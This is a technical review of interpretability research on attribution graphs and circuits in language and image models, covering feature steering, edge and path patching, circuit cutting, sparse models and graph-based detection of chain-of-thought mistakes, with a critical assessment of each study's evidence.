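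A useful ranking for insertion would therefore measure what differs between two answers. *Circuit-Diff* does this with its edits to single facts, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. It compares the graphs before and after the edit and selects the features whose role changed. It then tests the selection by changing those features in the original model and measuring the scores for the old and new answers.

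Over 24 edits to Gemma-2-2B, the top 5% of features chosen this way raised the new answer's logit by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number chosen by influence. For suppressing the old answer, the two methods were about equal, with drops of 42.4 and 41.3. After a filter removed features that also changed on unrelated prompts, influence did better at suppression, with a drop of 35.3 instead of 24.8. (These logits are relative to the average over all tokens.)

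*Circuit-Diff* also compared features chosen by graph influence with the same number chosen by activation, which the swap experiments did not do. In tests of single features on eight edits, ranking by activation fell to the level of random choice, while ranking by influence often did better than comparing graphs. This is fairly direct evidence that a graph can improve the choice of features, though the tests are small and descriptive, measure logits, and report each method at its best strength and range of layers. Comparing graphs also requires editing the model first, which is a lot of work for choosing features to steer.

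Attribution is also limited because it is most accurate for small changes. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) ranks autoencoder features by attribution, without building a graph, and checks whether steering the top one has the largest effect. In 28 combinations of model and task, attribution's advantage lasted for changes up to a feature's maximum activation but faded at five times that level. Many of the swaps use changes large enough for this to matter.

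The experiment lacks a control in which features are chosen and labelled without a graph. Probe prompting needs only a set of features and some text, so researchers could apply it to the most active features on the Dallas prompt, or to all of them. If swapping features from that list worked equally well, the graph would have saved some labelling but wouldn't have been necessary. Hanna and Ameisen's planning experiments selected features without using the arrows, which suggests that this kind of selection could work here.

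### An earlier case: removing gender from a classifier

Researchers combined attribution with human judgement before attribution graphs took their current form. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built graphs from autoencoder features and used them to change what a classifier relied on, a method they called SHIFT.

Their graphs estimate the effect of changing each feature in the original model. The simplest estimate is

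effect ≈ slope × (new activation − old activation)

where the slope is how fast the output score changes with the feature's activation. To make this more accurate for large changes, Marks and colleagues average the slope over ten points between the old and new values. They estimate the strength of connections in a similar way and average over many examples, so a graph can describe a task as well as a single prompt.

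The classifier had to tell professors from nurses using the activity of a very small language model, Pythia-70M, as it read their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier couldn't learn from the labels that profession mattered and gender didn't. On balanced data, it got the profession right 61.9% of the time overall, but only 24.4% of the time for the combination of gender and profession, out of four, on which it did worst.

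A person judged 55 of the features in the graph irrelevant to profession. Switching these off raised accuracy to 88.5% overall and 76.0% for the worst group. Then retraining the classifier, still on the biased data, raised these figures to 93.1% and 89.0%. A classifier trained on balanced data got 93.0% and 91.9%, so SHIFT recovered nearly all of the lost performance without balanced training data.

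Human judgement helped here too. When Marks and colleagues instead selected the features that most affected how well the classifier predicted gender, using balanced data to find them, overall accuracy was the same but accuracy for the worst group was only 62.9%. The same procedure with neurons did much worse, with 75.5% overall and 41.5% for the worst group, so the choice of units mattered more than the details of the ranking.

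SHIFT successfully uses a graph to decide what to change, but its task is easier than steering reasoning because it only removes information and the classifier has two possible answers. It also uses the graph as a list of features to inspect, without changing any connections.

Later researchers mostly turned SHIFT into a test of autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated it by using attribution to select the features, and *SAEBench* (2025) included a version in its set of benchmarks. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

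score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − original accuracy)

By this measure, the original experiment would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86, before retraining. A high score means that an autoencoder has separate features for gender and profession. It doesn't show that a graph was the best way to find them, because the benchmark compares autoencoders rather than ways of finding features.

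*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the gender experiment with autoencoders trained for a specialised subject, and worst-group accuracy rose from 76.0% to 88.5%. The specialised features captured some of what had previously been left in error nodes. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because 76.0% is also what Marks and colleagues got with a human judge, while the new experiment searched automatically over sets of up to 200 features. Still, better features may improve steering more than a better way to rank the existing ones.

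### Features that activation misses

A graph can also point to features that someone wouldn't find by searching for a concept. *DifFRACT* gives the clearest examples, from the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. The paper builds a graph for one feature inside the model, instead of for an output token, and tests that feature's sources by changing them and looking at the final image.

For "a baseball bat on a table", ranking features by their activation on "baseball bat" finds features for the bat itself. The graph also contains context features, which respond to related words such as "batter" and "glove". Suppressing five of these usually left a bat-shaped object with no sign of baseball, like a plain wooden stick. This happened in 87.5% of images, compared with 27.1% when the researchers suppressed five bat features. Suppressing the bat features more often removed the object or replaced it with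 something else, such as a ball.

The graph for a cat feature revealed another feature that is active on the word "dog" and inhibits the cat feature. A ranking by activation would have missed this inhibition, which the graph shows through the sign of its arrows. On prompts about dogs, reversing the inhibiting feature produced no cats in 36 images, and suppressing the dog features produced one. Doing both produced a cat in 36.1% of images. But the combined intervention also used a weaker setting for the dog features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the inhibiting feature.

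The most careful comparison in *DifFRACT* concerns colour. The model tends to draw stop signs red even when the prompt asks for a white one. The researchers suppressed a feature for red together with three others, and varied only how they chose those three. An annotator labelled 30 images for each combination of prompt and method, across eight prompts, without knowing which method had produced each image.

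| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Plus three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Plus three that most distinguish the prompt from a neutral one | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Plus three most often active with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Plus three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's advantage over co-activation, which picks features that are often active together with the red one, isn't statistically significant for colour. But changing the features picked by the graph destroys fewer objects, so the intervention seems more precise. The graph also does clearly better than ranking features by their activation on the prompt, but changing its features causes more damage.

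Three of the eight prompts came from an earlier test in which the same graph features had worked very well, which gives the graph an advantage. But the result also held on two other image models, with a vision-language model as the judge. On FLUX.1[dev], changing the graph's features fixed 81.9% of the images that originally had the wrong colour, compared with 62.7% for co-activation. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it fixed 65.7%, compared with 41.4% for co-activation. It also destroyed fewer objects on both models.

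Another experiment used a graph to find a better feature to suppress than one that already seemed suitable. A feature at layer 12 responded to reflections, and its graph showed that most of its input came from a similar feature at layer 11. Suppressing either feature could weaken a reflection. Among images where the reflection weakened, the water or mirror around it stayed intact in 38 of 44 when the layer 11 feature was suppressed, compared with 18 of 48 for the layer 12 feature. The labels alone would have given little reason to prefer the layer 11 feature.

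These results show that a graph can help someone choose a more precise intervention, even when simpler methods achieve the main goal about as often. It is less clear whether this is also true of reasoning in language models, because *DifFRACT* changed what appeared in images and chose its examples after inspecting about 2,000 features and 150 graphs.

### A circuit built from similarity

The word "circuit" sometimes refers to a much simpler kind of graph. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) connects autoencoder features in each layer it covers to features in the next covered layer if they are active on the same text and their decoder vectors point in similar directions. It keeps the connections that appear more often on examples of an unwanted behaviour than on contrasting examples. Then it averages the decoder vectors of the connected features in each layer and adds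 the result, scaled by a single strength, to the residual stream.

An arrow in an attribution graph is a calculated contribution, whereas CircuitSteer connects two features if they tend to occur together and their decoder vectors point in similar directions. Saadatinia and colleagues acknowledge that this only approximates causal influence. The features for Texas and "say Austin" represent different things, so their decoder vectors may well point in different directions, and CircuitSteer could leave out the reasoning step that an attribution graph is meant to show. CircuitSteer is better suited to finding versions of the same concept in several layers.

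Saadatinia and colleagues tested it on toxic text (two datasets), anger and sycophancy, in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared it with eight other methods. Four were a written instruction, a fine-tuning method called LoReFT, and two methods that steer with autoencoder features at a single layer (SpARE and SAE-SSV). The other four use directions in the model's activations: contrastive activation addition at one layer, the same method at several layers, representation engineering (RepE), and inference-time intervention (ITI), which changes selected attention heads.

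The scores in the next table are reductions in the measured probability of the behaviour, so higher is better. They exclude settings that made the text too repetitive or incoherent, as judged by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text.

| Behaviour | Gemma: CircuitSteer | Gemma: best alternative | Llama: CircuitSteer | Llama: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
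| Toxicity (RealToxicityPrompts) | 0.113 | 0.119 (ITI) | 0.128 | 0.125 (SAE-SSV) |
| Toxicity (Jigsaw) | 0.072 | 0.027 (ITI) | 0.034 | 0.077 (ITI) |
| Anger | 0.135 | 0.230 (ITI) | 0.091 | 0.147 (RepE) |
| Sycophancy | 0.057 | None | 0.156 | 0.356 (ITI) |

CircuitSteer was the only method with an acceptable setting in all eight cases, but it had the highest score in only three, so its advantage is consistency. That advantage depends partly on the limits the researchers chose, since a method gets no score if its reduction is below 0.02 or its perplexity falls outside the allowed range. They also chose the best strength separately for each method and case.

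Removing parts of the method tested whether the circuit mattered. On sycophancy in Gemma, none of the reduced versions worked within the limits. In other cases, the full circuit did no better than simpler choices. For toxicity in Gemma, dropping the requirement for similar directions increased the reduction from 0.075 to 0.088, and replacing the autoencoder features with random vectors still achieved 0.062. On sycophancy in Llama, steering at a single layer achieved 0.193 with almost no loss of fluency, compared with 0.128 for the full method.

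Saadatinia and colleagues conclude that all the components are necessary, but their results support this in only one of the four cases they tested. The method also uses connections only to select features. It then averages those features' vectors and applies the same directions to every prompt, regardless of the steps the model uses to reach its answer.

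## Can the connections be changed, or only the features?

In the swaps from Texas to California, researchers changed only features, so the graph's structure served at most as a guide. Showing that the structure itself can steer a model would require changing a connection.

### Cutting one arrow

An edge intervention changes what one feature passes to one other feature and leaves the first feature's other effects unchanged. Ablating the feature removes all of its effects at once. In the invented Dallas graph, the two interventions give different results.

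| Change | Texas | Input to "say Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 |
| Cut Dallas → "say Austin" | 4 | 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 |
| Cut Dallas → Texas | 1 | 0.75 + 2 + 1 = 3.75 |
| Set Dallas to zero | 1 | 0.75 + 2 + 0 = 2.75 |

The two cuts separate Dallas's direct effect on "say Austin" from its effect through Texas, which ablating Dallas can't do.

On a single prompt, though, cutting an arrow is less different from changing a feature than it sounds. Cutting Dallas → Texas lowers Texas from 4 to 1 and does nothing else, so setting Texas to 1 has the same effect. In general, if the target's threshold is zero, cutting the arrow from s to t gives the target a new activation of

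ReLU(input to t − A(s → t))

Anyone who can set a feature's value can therefore imitate the cut, and the arrow's strength tells them which value to choose.

Across many prompts, a true edge intervention would have fewer unwanted effects than changing a feature. Holding Texas at 1 would also weaken it when the prompt mentions Houston, while cutting the arrow from Dallas to Texas would not affect the Houston prompt. The cut would also preserve Dallas's other effects, such as helping the model name the city's football team.

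### Path patching

Researchers already have a standard way to change one connection between larger parts of a model, namely attention heads and whole MLP layers. It relies on the fact that each part reads a sum of what earlier parts wrote. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, writes the input to a part r as

input to r = sum over earlier parts w of [z(w, r) × a(w) + (1 − z(w, r)) × ã(w)]

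Here a(w) is what part w writes on the current prompt, and ã(w) is what it writes on a similar prompt with a different answer. The switch z(w, r) is 1 if the connection is open and 0 if it is cut. A cut connection carries ã(w) instead of a(w). Sending zero instead could put the model in an unfamiliar state, making it impossible to tell whether the answer changed because the connection mattered or because the input was strange.

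Path patching changes one such switch and measures the effect. In their survey, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define the effect of the connection from i to j as

effect(i → j) = M(normal run) − M(run with only that connection's signal replaced)

where M is a score such as the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. With a Dallas prompt and an Oakland prompt, part j would receive what part i writes about Oakland, while every other part would still receive what i writes about Dallas.

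The method needs a separate run for each connection. Senthil Kumar counts 2,041 connections in GPT-2 and 43,993 in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whereas an attribution graph can have millions of arrows. Edge attribution patching is faster because it uses slopes to estimate every connection's effect from two forward runs and one backward run. Like an attribution graph, it's most accurate for small changes.

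Two studies have used connections between attention heads, or routes through them, to change what a model does. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) removed or strengthened the signal from one head to another. One version of the experiment changed the signal only where the second head read it. Strengthening a connection improved the model's performance, so adjusting these connections can move performance in either direction.

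*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) comes closer to steering an answer. The researchers studied 10-layer transformers on problems with three inputs, N, B and D. At layer 1, they replaced what the output positions read from one of D's tokens with what those positions would have read in a problem with a different D, leaving the residual stream at the token itself unchanged. The model then gave the answer for the new D in 67.6% of cases and the original answer in 25.1%. The new answer appeared about 80% of the time in two of the three models they had trained, but only 43% of the time in the third. When the researchers patched the whole route from problems that differed only in N or B, the model did not switch to those problems' answers, so the route seems to carry D specifically.

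### Why arrows between features are harder

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes a single connection between two transcoder features in an attribution graph without changing the source feature's other effects. The published interventions set feature values. Users of the library from Hanna and colleagues specify these values, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* and Yang and colleagues also tested their graphs by setting them.

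The closest example to changing a connection is the Aunt Sally experiment, in which Kamath and colleagues changed how certain features affected attention but not what the model could copy. So researchers can change one of a feature's effects without changing the rest, and this can change the answer. But the arrows in an ordinary attribution graph don't show how features affect attention.

One difficulty is that an arrow's weight, as Ameisen and colleagues define it, is a sum over many parallel paths. To cut the arrow at its source, an experimenter would have to intercept every path.

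Cutting the arrow at the Texas end is also difficult, because the original model has no separate unit for the Texas feature. Its MLP layer takes the whole residual stream as input. Removing Dallas's contribution from that input would stop Dallas from influencing Texas there, but it would also affect every other feature at that layer that responds to Dallas. The alternative, as in the imitation described above, is to calculate what Texas's activation would have been without the arrow and set it to that value. This depends on the arrow having the right strength.

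Near-duplicate features make a connection harder to remove because they add more arrows to cut. If a Dallas supernode had five features, there could be 30 arrows between it and the six Texas features in Gemma-2-2B, and cutting one would leave up to 29. Even if an experimenter cuts them all, the Dallas features can still influence the Texas features by changing the model's attention patterns, unless those patterns are frozen.

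Most tests of arrows therefore change the source feature and measure the target, as constrained patching does. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) did this on a large scale with graphs of autoencoder features, in which an arrow runs from a feature in one turn of a conversation to a feature in another layer. The researchers added a unit of the source feature's direction at every token of its turn and recorded how much the target's input changed. They tested the 40 strongest arrows between layers in each graph, over 300 conversations. The arrows' strengths agreed substantially with the measured effects for all three types of autoencoder. This is good evidence about strong arrows, but the experiment didn't test weak ones, and it doesn't isolate the arrow because the source feature's other effects changed too.

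More accurate arrows may not improve steering, either. Li tried to correct for features that switch on or off after an intervention by keeping the arrows to inactive features, adding the predicted change to every feature's score, and then recalculating which features are active. When Li zeroed one feature in a small Pythia model, the correction reduced the median error in the predicted change at the next layer from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. But the corrected method was worse than the ordinary graph at predicting the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. When translated back into the model's activity, the features that had switched on or off represented a bigger change than actually occurred in the model.

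### Cutting a whole circuit

There is much more evidence on connections between attention heads and MLP layers. Senthil Kumar tested four tasks on eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In the first task, the model must complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For each task and model, Senthil Kumar found a set of connections that was enough to do the task, then cut only those connections. As a control, Senthil Kumar cut the same number of random connections instead. The table gives median accuracy.

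| Task | Nothing cut | Circuit cut | Random connections cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Completing Python documentation | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

On the first task, 0.50 is chance, so cutting the circuit removed the model's ability to do the task, while cutting random connections barely affected it. In the previous section's feature swaps, however, changing random features usually removed the original answer. The difference may be partly because cutting connections is gentler, since a cut connection still carries a realistic signal from a similar prompt.

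Random connections are a weak control, because most connections in a model probably have little to do with any one task. A stricter test replaced each head that fed the final output with another head from the same layer. Median accuracy fell by 0.62, and 30 of the 32 circuits did no better than chance. So the result depends on which heads feed the output, not just on their layer.

These circuits come from models that Senthil Kumar changed by repeatedly cutting the weakest connections and then training a small add-on (a low-rank adapter) so that the model gives its original outputs through the remaining connections. The procedure keeps a cut only if accuracy on the task and general language ability stay within set limits. The resulting circuits were 8.1 times smaller on average than those that the best standard method found in the unchanged models.

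The extra training matters because single connections in an ordinary model rarely have much effect. Senthil Kumar cut the connections in each circuit one at a time and counted how many lowered accuracy by at least 0.05. The median share was 0% in the comparison circuits from unchanged models and 100% in the trained circuits with eight connections or fewer. An ordinary model seems to have enough spare routes that changing any one connection is not a useful way to steer it. Training can remove the spare routes, but the circuit then describes the trained model rather than the original. Still, the trained circuits chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples.

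In the name task, Senthil Kumar also used the connections to steer. Earlier researchers had found heads in GPT-2 that send later heads information about which name to avoid. Senthil Kumar replaced this information with information from another prompt, along the same set of connections in each version of the model. The answer changed as predicted in 93.0% of prompt pairs in the trained circuit, 73.5% in a circuit of matched accuracy from the unchanged model, and 64.5% in the whole unchanged model. With a random set of connections of the same size, the figure was only 3%. This is the best evidence here that changing connections can produce a chosen answer, and the result partly holds without retraining. But GPT-2's method for this task is unusually well understood, and the connections used here run between whole heads, each of which may carry several kinds of information.

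### Models with few connections

Another approach is to build a model whose connections are simple from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each remaining weight connects two units, so cutting a connection means setting one number to zero.

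The circuits are small enough to draw in full. One model uses 12 units and 9 connections to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One unit detects a quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Across 20 tasks, circuits in the sparse models were on average about 16 times smaller than circuits in an ordinary model with similar overall performance.

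A second circuit shows what the connections can add to a list of units. It determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to mean a nested list. Extra items in the list should dilute the average, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. It did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This prediction depends on how the parts are connected, so the labels "open bracket" and "nested list" wouldn't have been enough to make it. However, Gao and colleagues made the model fail by changing its input, and their main tests of the circuits removed units instead of individual connections.

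Most people want to steer existing models. For this, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with bridges between them. Before each attention layer and each MLP layer, an encoder translates the ordinary model's activity into the sparse model's, and a decoder translates it back. Training pushes runs that switch between the two models partway to match the ordinary model's output. A researcher can then change a unit in the sparse model, where its role is clear, and carry the change over to the ordinary model.

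Because the decoder is linear, the change adds a vector to the ordinary model's activations, much like steering with a transcoder feature. The bridges translate activations, and the ordinary model has no counterparts to the sparse model's connections that could be cut. Gao and colleagues describe this work as preliminary. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, because sparse models are very inefficient to train and run.

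### Following a change through the model

Researchers can also use a graph to trace the effect of steering after it has happened. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* does this for Gemma3-27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. The researchers added a vector for a concept such as "bread" at layer 37 and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. It sometimes answered yes, but never when they had injected nothing.

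In the graph for "bread", the vector activates some features related to food and others with no obvious link to it. These feed into "evidence carrier" features, which suppress "gate" features in later layers. The gates promote the answer "No", so suppressing them lets the model answer "Yes".

To test the link, the researchers returned the evidence carriers to their values from a run without an injection. The activation of the main gate roughly doubled, as it should if the carriers normally suppress it. As a control, they did the same to features with only weak connections to the gate, and this had little effect. When they returned the gates to their normal values, the model's rate of detecting the injection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

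The researchers changed only features, never a connection by itself, and each stage of the chain responded in the predicted direction. Changing a single connection would probably have had very little effect, because there are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers and removing the top-ranked ones reduced detection only modestly.

The route can also depend on the steering method. The researchers trained a separate vector that made the model much better at reporting injected concepts. In the graph for this vector, the gates matter less and the evidence carriers matter more. A plan to control detection through the gates, based on the first graph, might therefore work less well with this vector in place.

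### Several circuits for one mechanism

For a graph to be useful for steering, its connections should be the ones the model relies on, and they should stay the same when the task does. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* for circuits of attention heads and MLP layers in five Pythia models. The models had to copy a repeated sequence, producing "D" after "A B C D … A B C". Some versions of the task used common words and others used rarer ones. They extracted 75 circuits with an automated method that removes connections whose loss hardly affects the output.

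The circuits for common and rare words looked different, and those for rarer words were larger, but this doesn't show that the model copies them in different ways. Even repeated extractions with words of the same frequency gave different circuits. Connections found only with one group of words also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

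Redundancy can explain this. If two routes carry the same information, the method can remove either one but must then keep the other, and a small difference in the prompts can decide which survives. Cutting the surviving route in the full model might have no effect, because the full model still has the other one. To check that their tests could detect real differences, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to use two separate rules, and the tests showed that the circuits in these models did different things.

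They also tested circuits in two ways, keeping either every outgoing connection of each part or only the connections that the method selected. Keeping every connection gave accuracies up to 85 percentage points higher, so a circuit can include the right parts and still leave out many of the connections they need. This is a serious problem for the claim that a graph's structure makes steering work, because a successful intervention on features leaves all their outgoing connections in place, including those missing from the graph.

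Bayat Makou and colleagues leave open whether circuits made of features have the same problem. Attribution graphs should avoid part of it, because they are calculated directly rather than found by a search that discards one of two equivalent routes. The same prompt, transcoder and settings always give the same graph. But pruning can still hide an equivalent route, and a different prompt or transcoder can give a different graph.

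Li's work suggests that the connections in a graph depend heavily on the choice of features. Li trained several autoencoders on the same small model from different random starting points, then translated a graph from one set of features into another. Much of the graph disappeared when each autoencoder kept only its own active features, and the missing part lay on features that fell just short of becoming active. Two people could therefore study the same model on the same text and get different sets of connections to change, even if neither made a mistake.

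## Can a graph find and correct mistakes in written reasoning?

Even if a graph's individual connections depend on the choice of features, its overall statistics may still show whether a computation is going wrong. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested this on chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), detects arithmetic mistakes well. They also used it to correct mistakes, but report only two cases.

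### Detecting mistakes from graph statistics

Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained a transcoder for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's open model. They had the model work step by step through Boolean expressions (combinations of "true" and "false"), arithmetic expressions, and GSM8K, a dataset of school-level math word problems. For each step, they computed an attribution graph at the last token, pruned it, and reduced it to a list of statistics.

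The statistics come in three families. Global statistics count the nodes and measure how certain the model is about the next token. Node statistics cover how active and influential the features are, and which layers they are in. Topological statistics describe the graph's shape, such as how densely the arrows connect the nodes, whether a few nodes act as hubs, and the length of the shortest path from the prompt to the output. A gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, learns to predict from these statistics whether a step is wrong.

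The classifier learns from labelled steps. Zhao and colleagues had a larger model judge every step, and for the Boolean and arithmetic problems they also checked each step by calculation. After each step, they asked the model what remained of the expression and compared its value with the original's. If a model working on 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) multiplies 7 by 14 too early, it is left with 98 + 7, which is 105 instead of 147. They kept a label only if the two methods agreed, and discarded everything after the first wrong step. The GSM8K labels come from the judge alone, so they are probably less accurate.

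Zhao and colleagues measure the classifier's performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

| Method | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten other methods | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |
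| CRV trained on the same task | 75.9 | 92.5 | 70.2 |
| CRV trained on Boolean | – | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| CRV trained on arithmetic | 61.6 | – | 57.0 |
| CRV trained on GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | – |
| CRV trained on all three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |

CRV does best on every task after training on that task, but it transfers poorly. A classifier trained on arithmetic scores only 57.0% on GSM8K, although those problems also involve arithmetic, and one trained on Boolean logic does worse than guessing on GSM8K. These statistics therefore seem to contain no general sign of faulty reasoning, and CRV would need labelled mistakes for each new kind of problem.

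The other methods may also be weak baselines. The best ones use only the model's scores for the next token. Two others are classifiers trained on the model's internal activity, averaged over the step, and they barely beat guessing, scoring 53–56%. On Boolean logic and GSM8K, these classifiers worked best on the embeddings, which represent the tokens before the model has processed them. A better classifier that doesn't use a graph might narrow the gap.

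It's also unclear how much the graph's structure contributes. Zhao and colleagues removed one family of statistics at a time on arithmetic, and the score fell from 92.5% to 88.3% without the node statistics, 89.6% without the global ones and 90.9% without the topological ones. The graph's shape therefore mattered least of the three. The node statistics include both influence, which depends on the arrows, and plain activations, which don't require a graph, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test the two separately.

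A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms, because most steps are correct. To catch 95% of the mistakes in arithmetic, CRV has to flag 37.1% of the correct steps. Only 1.2% of the steps are wrong, so among 10,000 steps it would catch 114 of the 120 mistakes and raise about 3,670 false alarms. To catch 95% of the mistakes on GSM8K, it would have to flag 79.6% of the correct steps. An automatic system that changed the model's activity at every flagged step would mostly interfere with correct reasoning.

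These scores also come from graphs computed after the model has written the step, which is too late to prevent a mistake. With graphs from the end of the previous step, the score was 68.7% on Boolean logic, 86.0% on arithmetic and 70.3% on GSM8K. The arithmetic result is fairly encouraging, but the classifier may partly be detecting that the next step is hard rather than that the model will get it wrong.

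### Two corrected calculations

In the first correction, the model had to calculate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 to get 98, added 7 and answered 105. CRV flagged the multiplication as a mistake, and the statistics it used showed an unusually high activation in a late layer. In the graph, Zhao and colleagues found a very active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. They reran the model up to the mistake and set this feature to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21, multiplied by 7 and got the correct answer, 147.

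In the second case, −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model correctly reached 41 but subtracted it from −1, which gave −42. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the model had failed to treat the minus sign as multiplication by −1. They amplified a multiplication feature just before the mistake, and the model wrote −1 × 41 = −41.

The first correction probably didn't change the model's internal reasoning at that point. A last-layer feature writes to the residual stream after all the attention layers and all the earlier MLP layers have run, so it can only affect the scores for the next token. Setting it to zero presumably lowered the score for "Multiply", and the model wrote "Add" instead. Everything after that could follow from the new word. Typing "Add" for the model, or forbidding "Multiply", might have worked just as well, but Zhao and colleagues don't report trying either.

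Changing one word at the right moment is still a way to steer written reasoning, because the words a model has written affect what it writes next, but it doesn't require an attribution graph. The corrected step in the second case also starts with a different word, "Multiply" instead of "Subtract". Zhao and colleagues don't give that feature's layer or the strength they used, so the intervention may or may not have changed more than the choice of word.

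It is also unclear how the graph led to the first feature. Zhao and colleagues say that their main experiments use graphs from the end of each step, which explain the token after the step. A last-layer feature can't feed into the computation at later positions, so unless they made an exception here, the multiplication feature in the graph was active after the model had written 98. But they suppressed it at an earlier point, where the model was choosing what to do, and the graph doesn't explain that choice.

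The classifier can't choose the correction by itself, because its statistics ignore what the features mean. Zhao and colleagues list this as a limitation. They decided that there was too much multiplication in one case and too little in the other, which is easy to see by reading the mistaken steps. Someone who didn't know the right method wouldn't know whether to increase or reduce the multiplication.

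Two chosen examples are not enough to support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that their signatures of error are "causally implicated" in the mistakes. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives a success rate or the number of attempts, and there are no controls with other features. A proper test would apply one rule to every flagged step, count how many wrong steps it fixes and how many correct ones it breaks, and compare those counts with the results of asking the model to write the step again.

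It is unclear whether the corrections were made on the original Llama or on the modified model, in which transcoders replace the MLP layers. The paper says that all analysis after the replacement used the modified model, so the corrections presumably did too, but their descriptions say only "the model". The statistics make this less certain, because they include the influence of error nodes, and a model that runs entirely on transcoders has no reconstruction errors to add back. If the corrections did use the modified model, they don't show that the same change would fix the original Llama.

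Zhao and colleagues call the corrections a proof of concept and describe CRV as a scientific instrument that takes too much computation for everyday checking. They also left out the models that matter most for steering reasoning, those trained to search and backtrack in long chains of thought, because single steps are harder to study in these models.

### A graph covers one token

In the first example, a graph for the token "98" would have "7" and "14" as inputs and might show a correct multiplication. The mistake was the decision to multiply, which belongs in the graph for an earlier token. A chain of thought with 500 tokens has 500 such graphs, and the inputs to each include everything the model has already written.

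Another difficulty is that models usually sample their tokens. If "Multiply" has a probability of 55% and "Add" has 45%, a graph can explain those probabilities but not why the model chose one token over the other in a particular run. An intervention that seems to fix the answer may also have done nothing, with the answer changing by chance, unless the experimenter repeats the run many times or always takes the most likely token.

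Chang (2026), in *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)*, argues that tools made for a single forward pass are poorly suited to long reasoning. A model may pursue a wrong approach for dozens of sentences, write "wait", and start again, so the pass that produces the final answer reveals little about how the model got there. Experiments that edit the text are also difficult. If researchers change a sentence and keep the later text fixed, the model reads text it might never have written. If they let the model continue freely, the new text may be so different that the two versions are hard to compare.

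Chang's alternative is to look for pivots, tokens where the model is uncertain or its predictions shift. At each pivot, Chang leaves the text unchanged, blocks attention to one earlier chunk of 16 tokens, and measures how the next-token probabilities change. In 355 of 500 maths problems, blocking chunks had a larger effect at pivots than at matched random positions. Across four models, the most influential 5% of earlier chunks accounted for roughly a quarter of the total influence.

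This could help someone choose which few tokens to study with an attribution graph, and Chang suggests it as a starting point for that kind of analysis. It doesn't steer the model by itself, because the model never continues from the changed probabilities. Blocking attention at the pivot also leaves in place any information that other tokens have already taken from the chunk.

### Graphs between pieces of text

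Some researchers instead draw graphs of the written reasoning itself, and these are also called attribution graphs. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduced one such method, CAGE. The graph's nodes are the tokens or sentences of the prompt and the response, and each arrow shows how much an earlier node influenced a later one. One way to measure this influence is to replace a sentence with meaningless tokens and see how far the probability of a later sentence falls.

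CAGE sets negative influences to zero and scales the weights of the arrows into each piece of text so that they sum to 1. It then adds up the influence along direct and indirect routes between pieces, using the formula that Ameisen and colleagues use for features.

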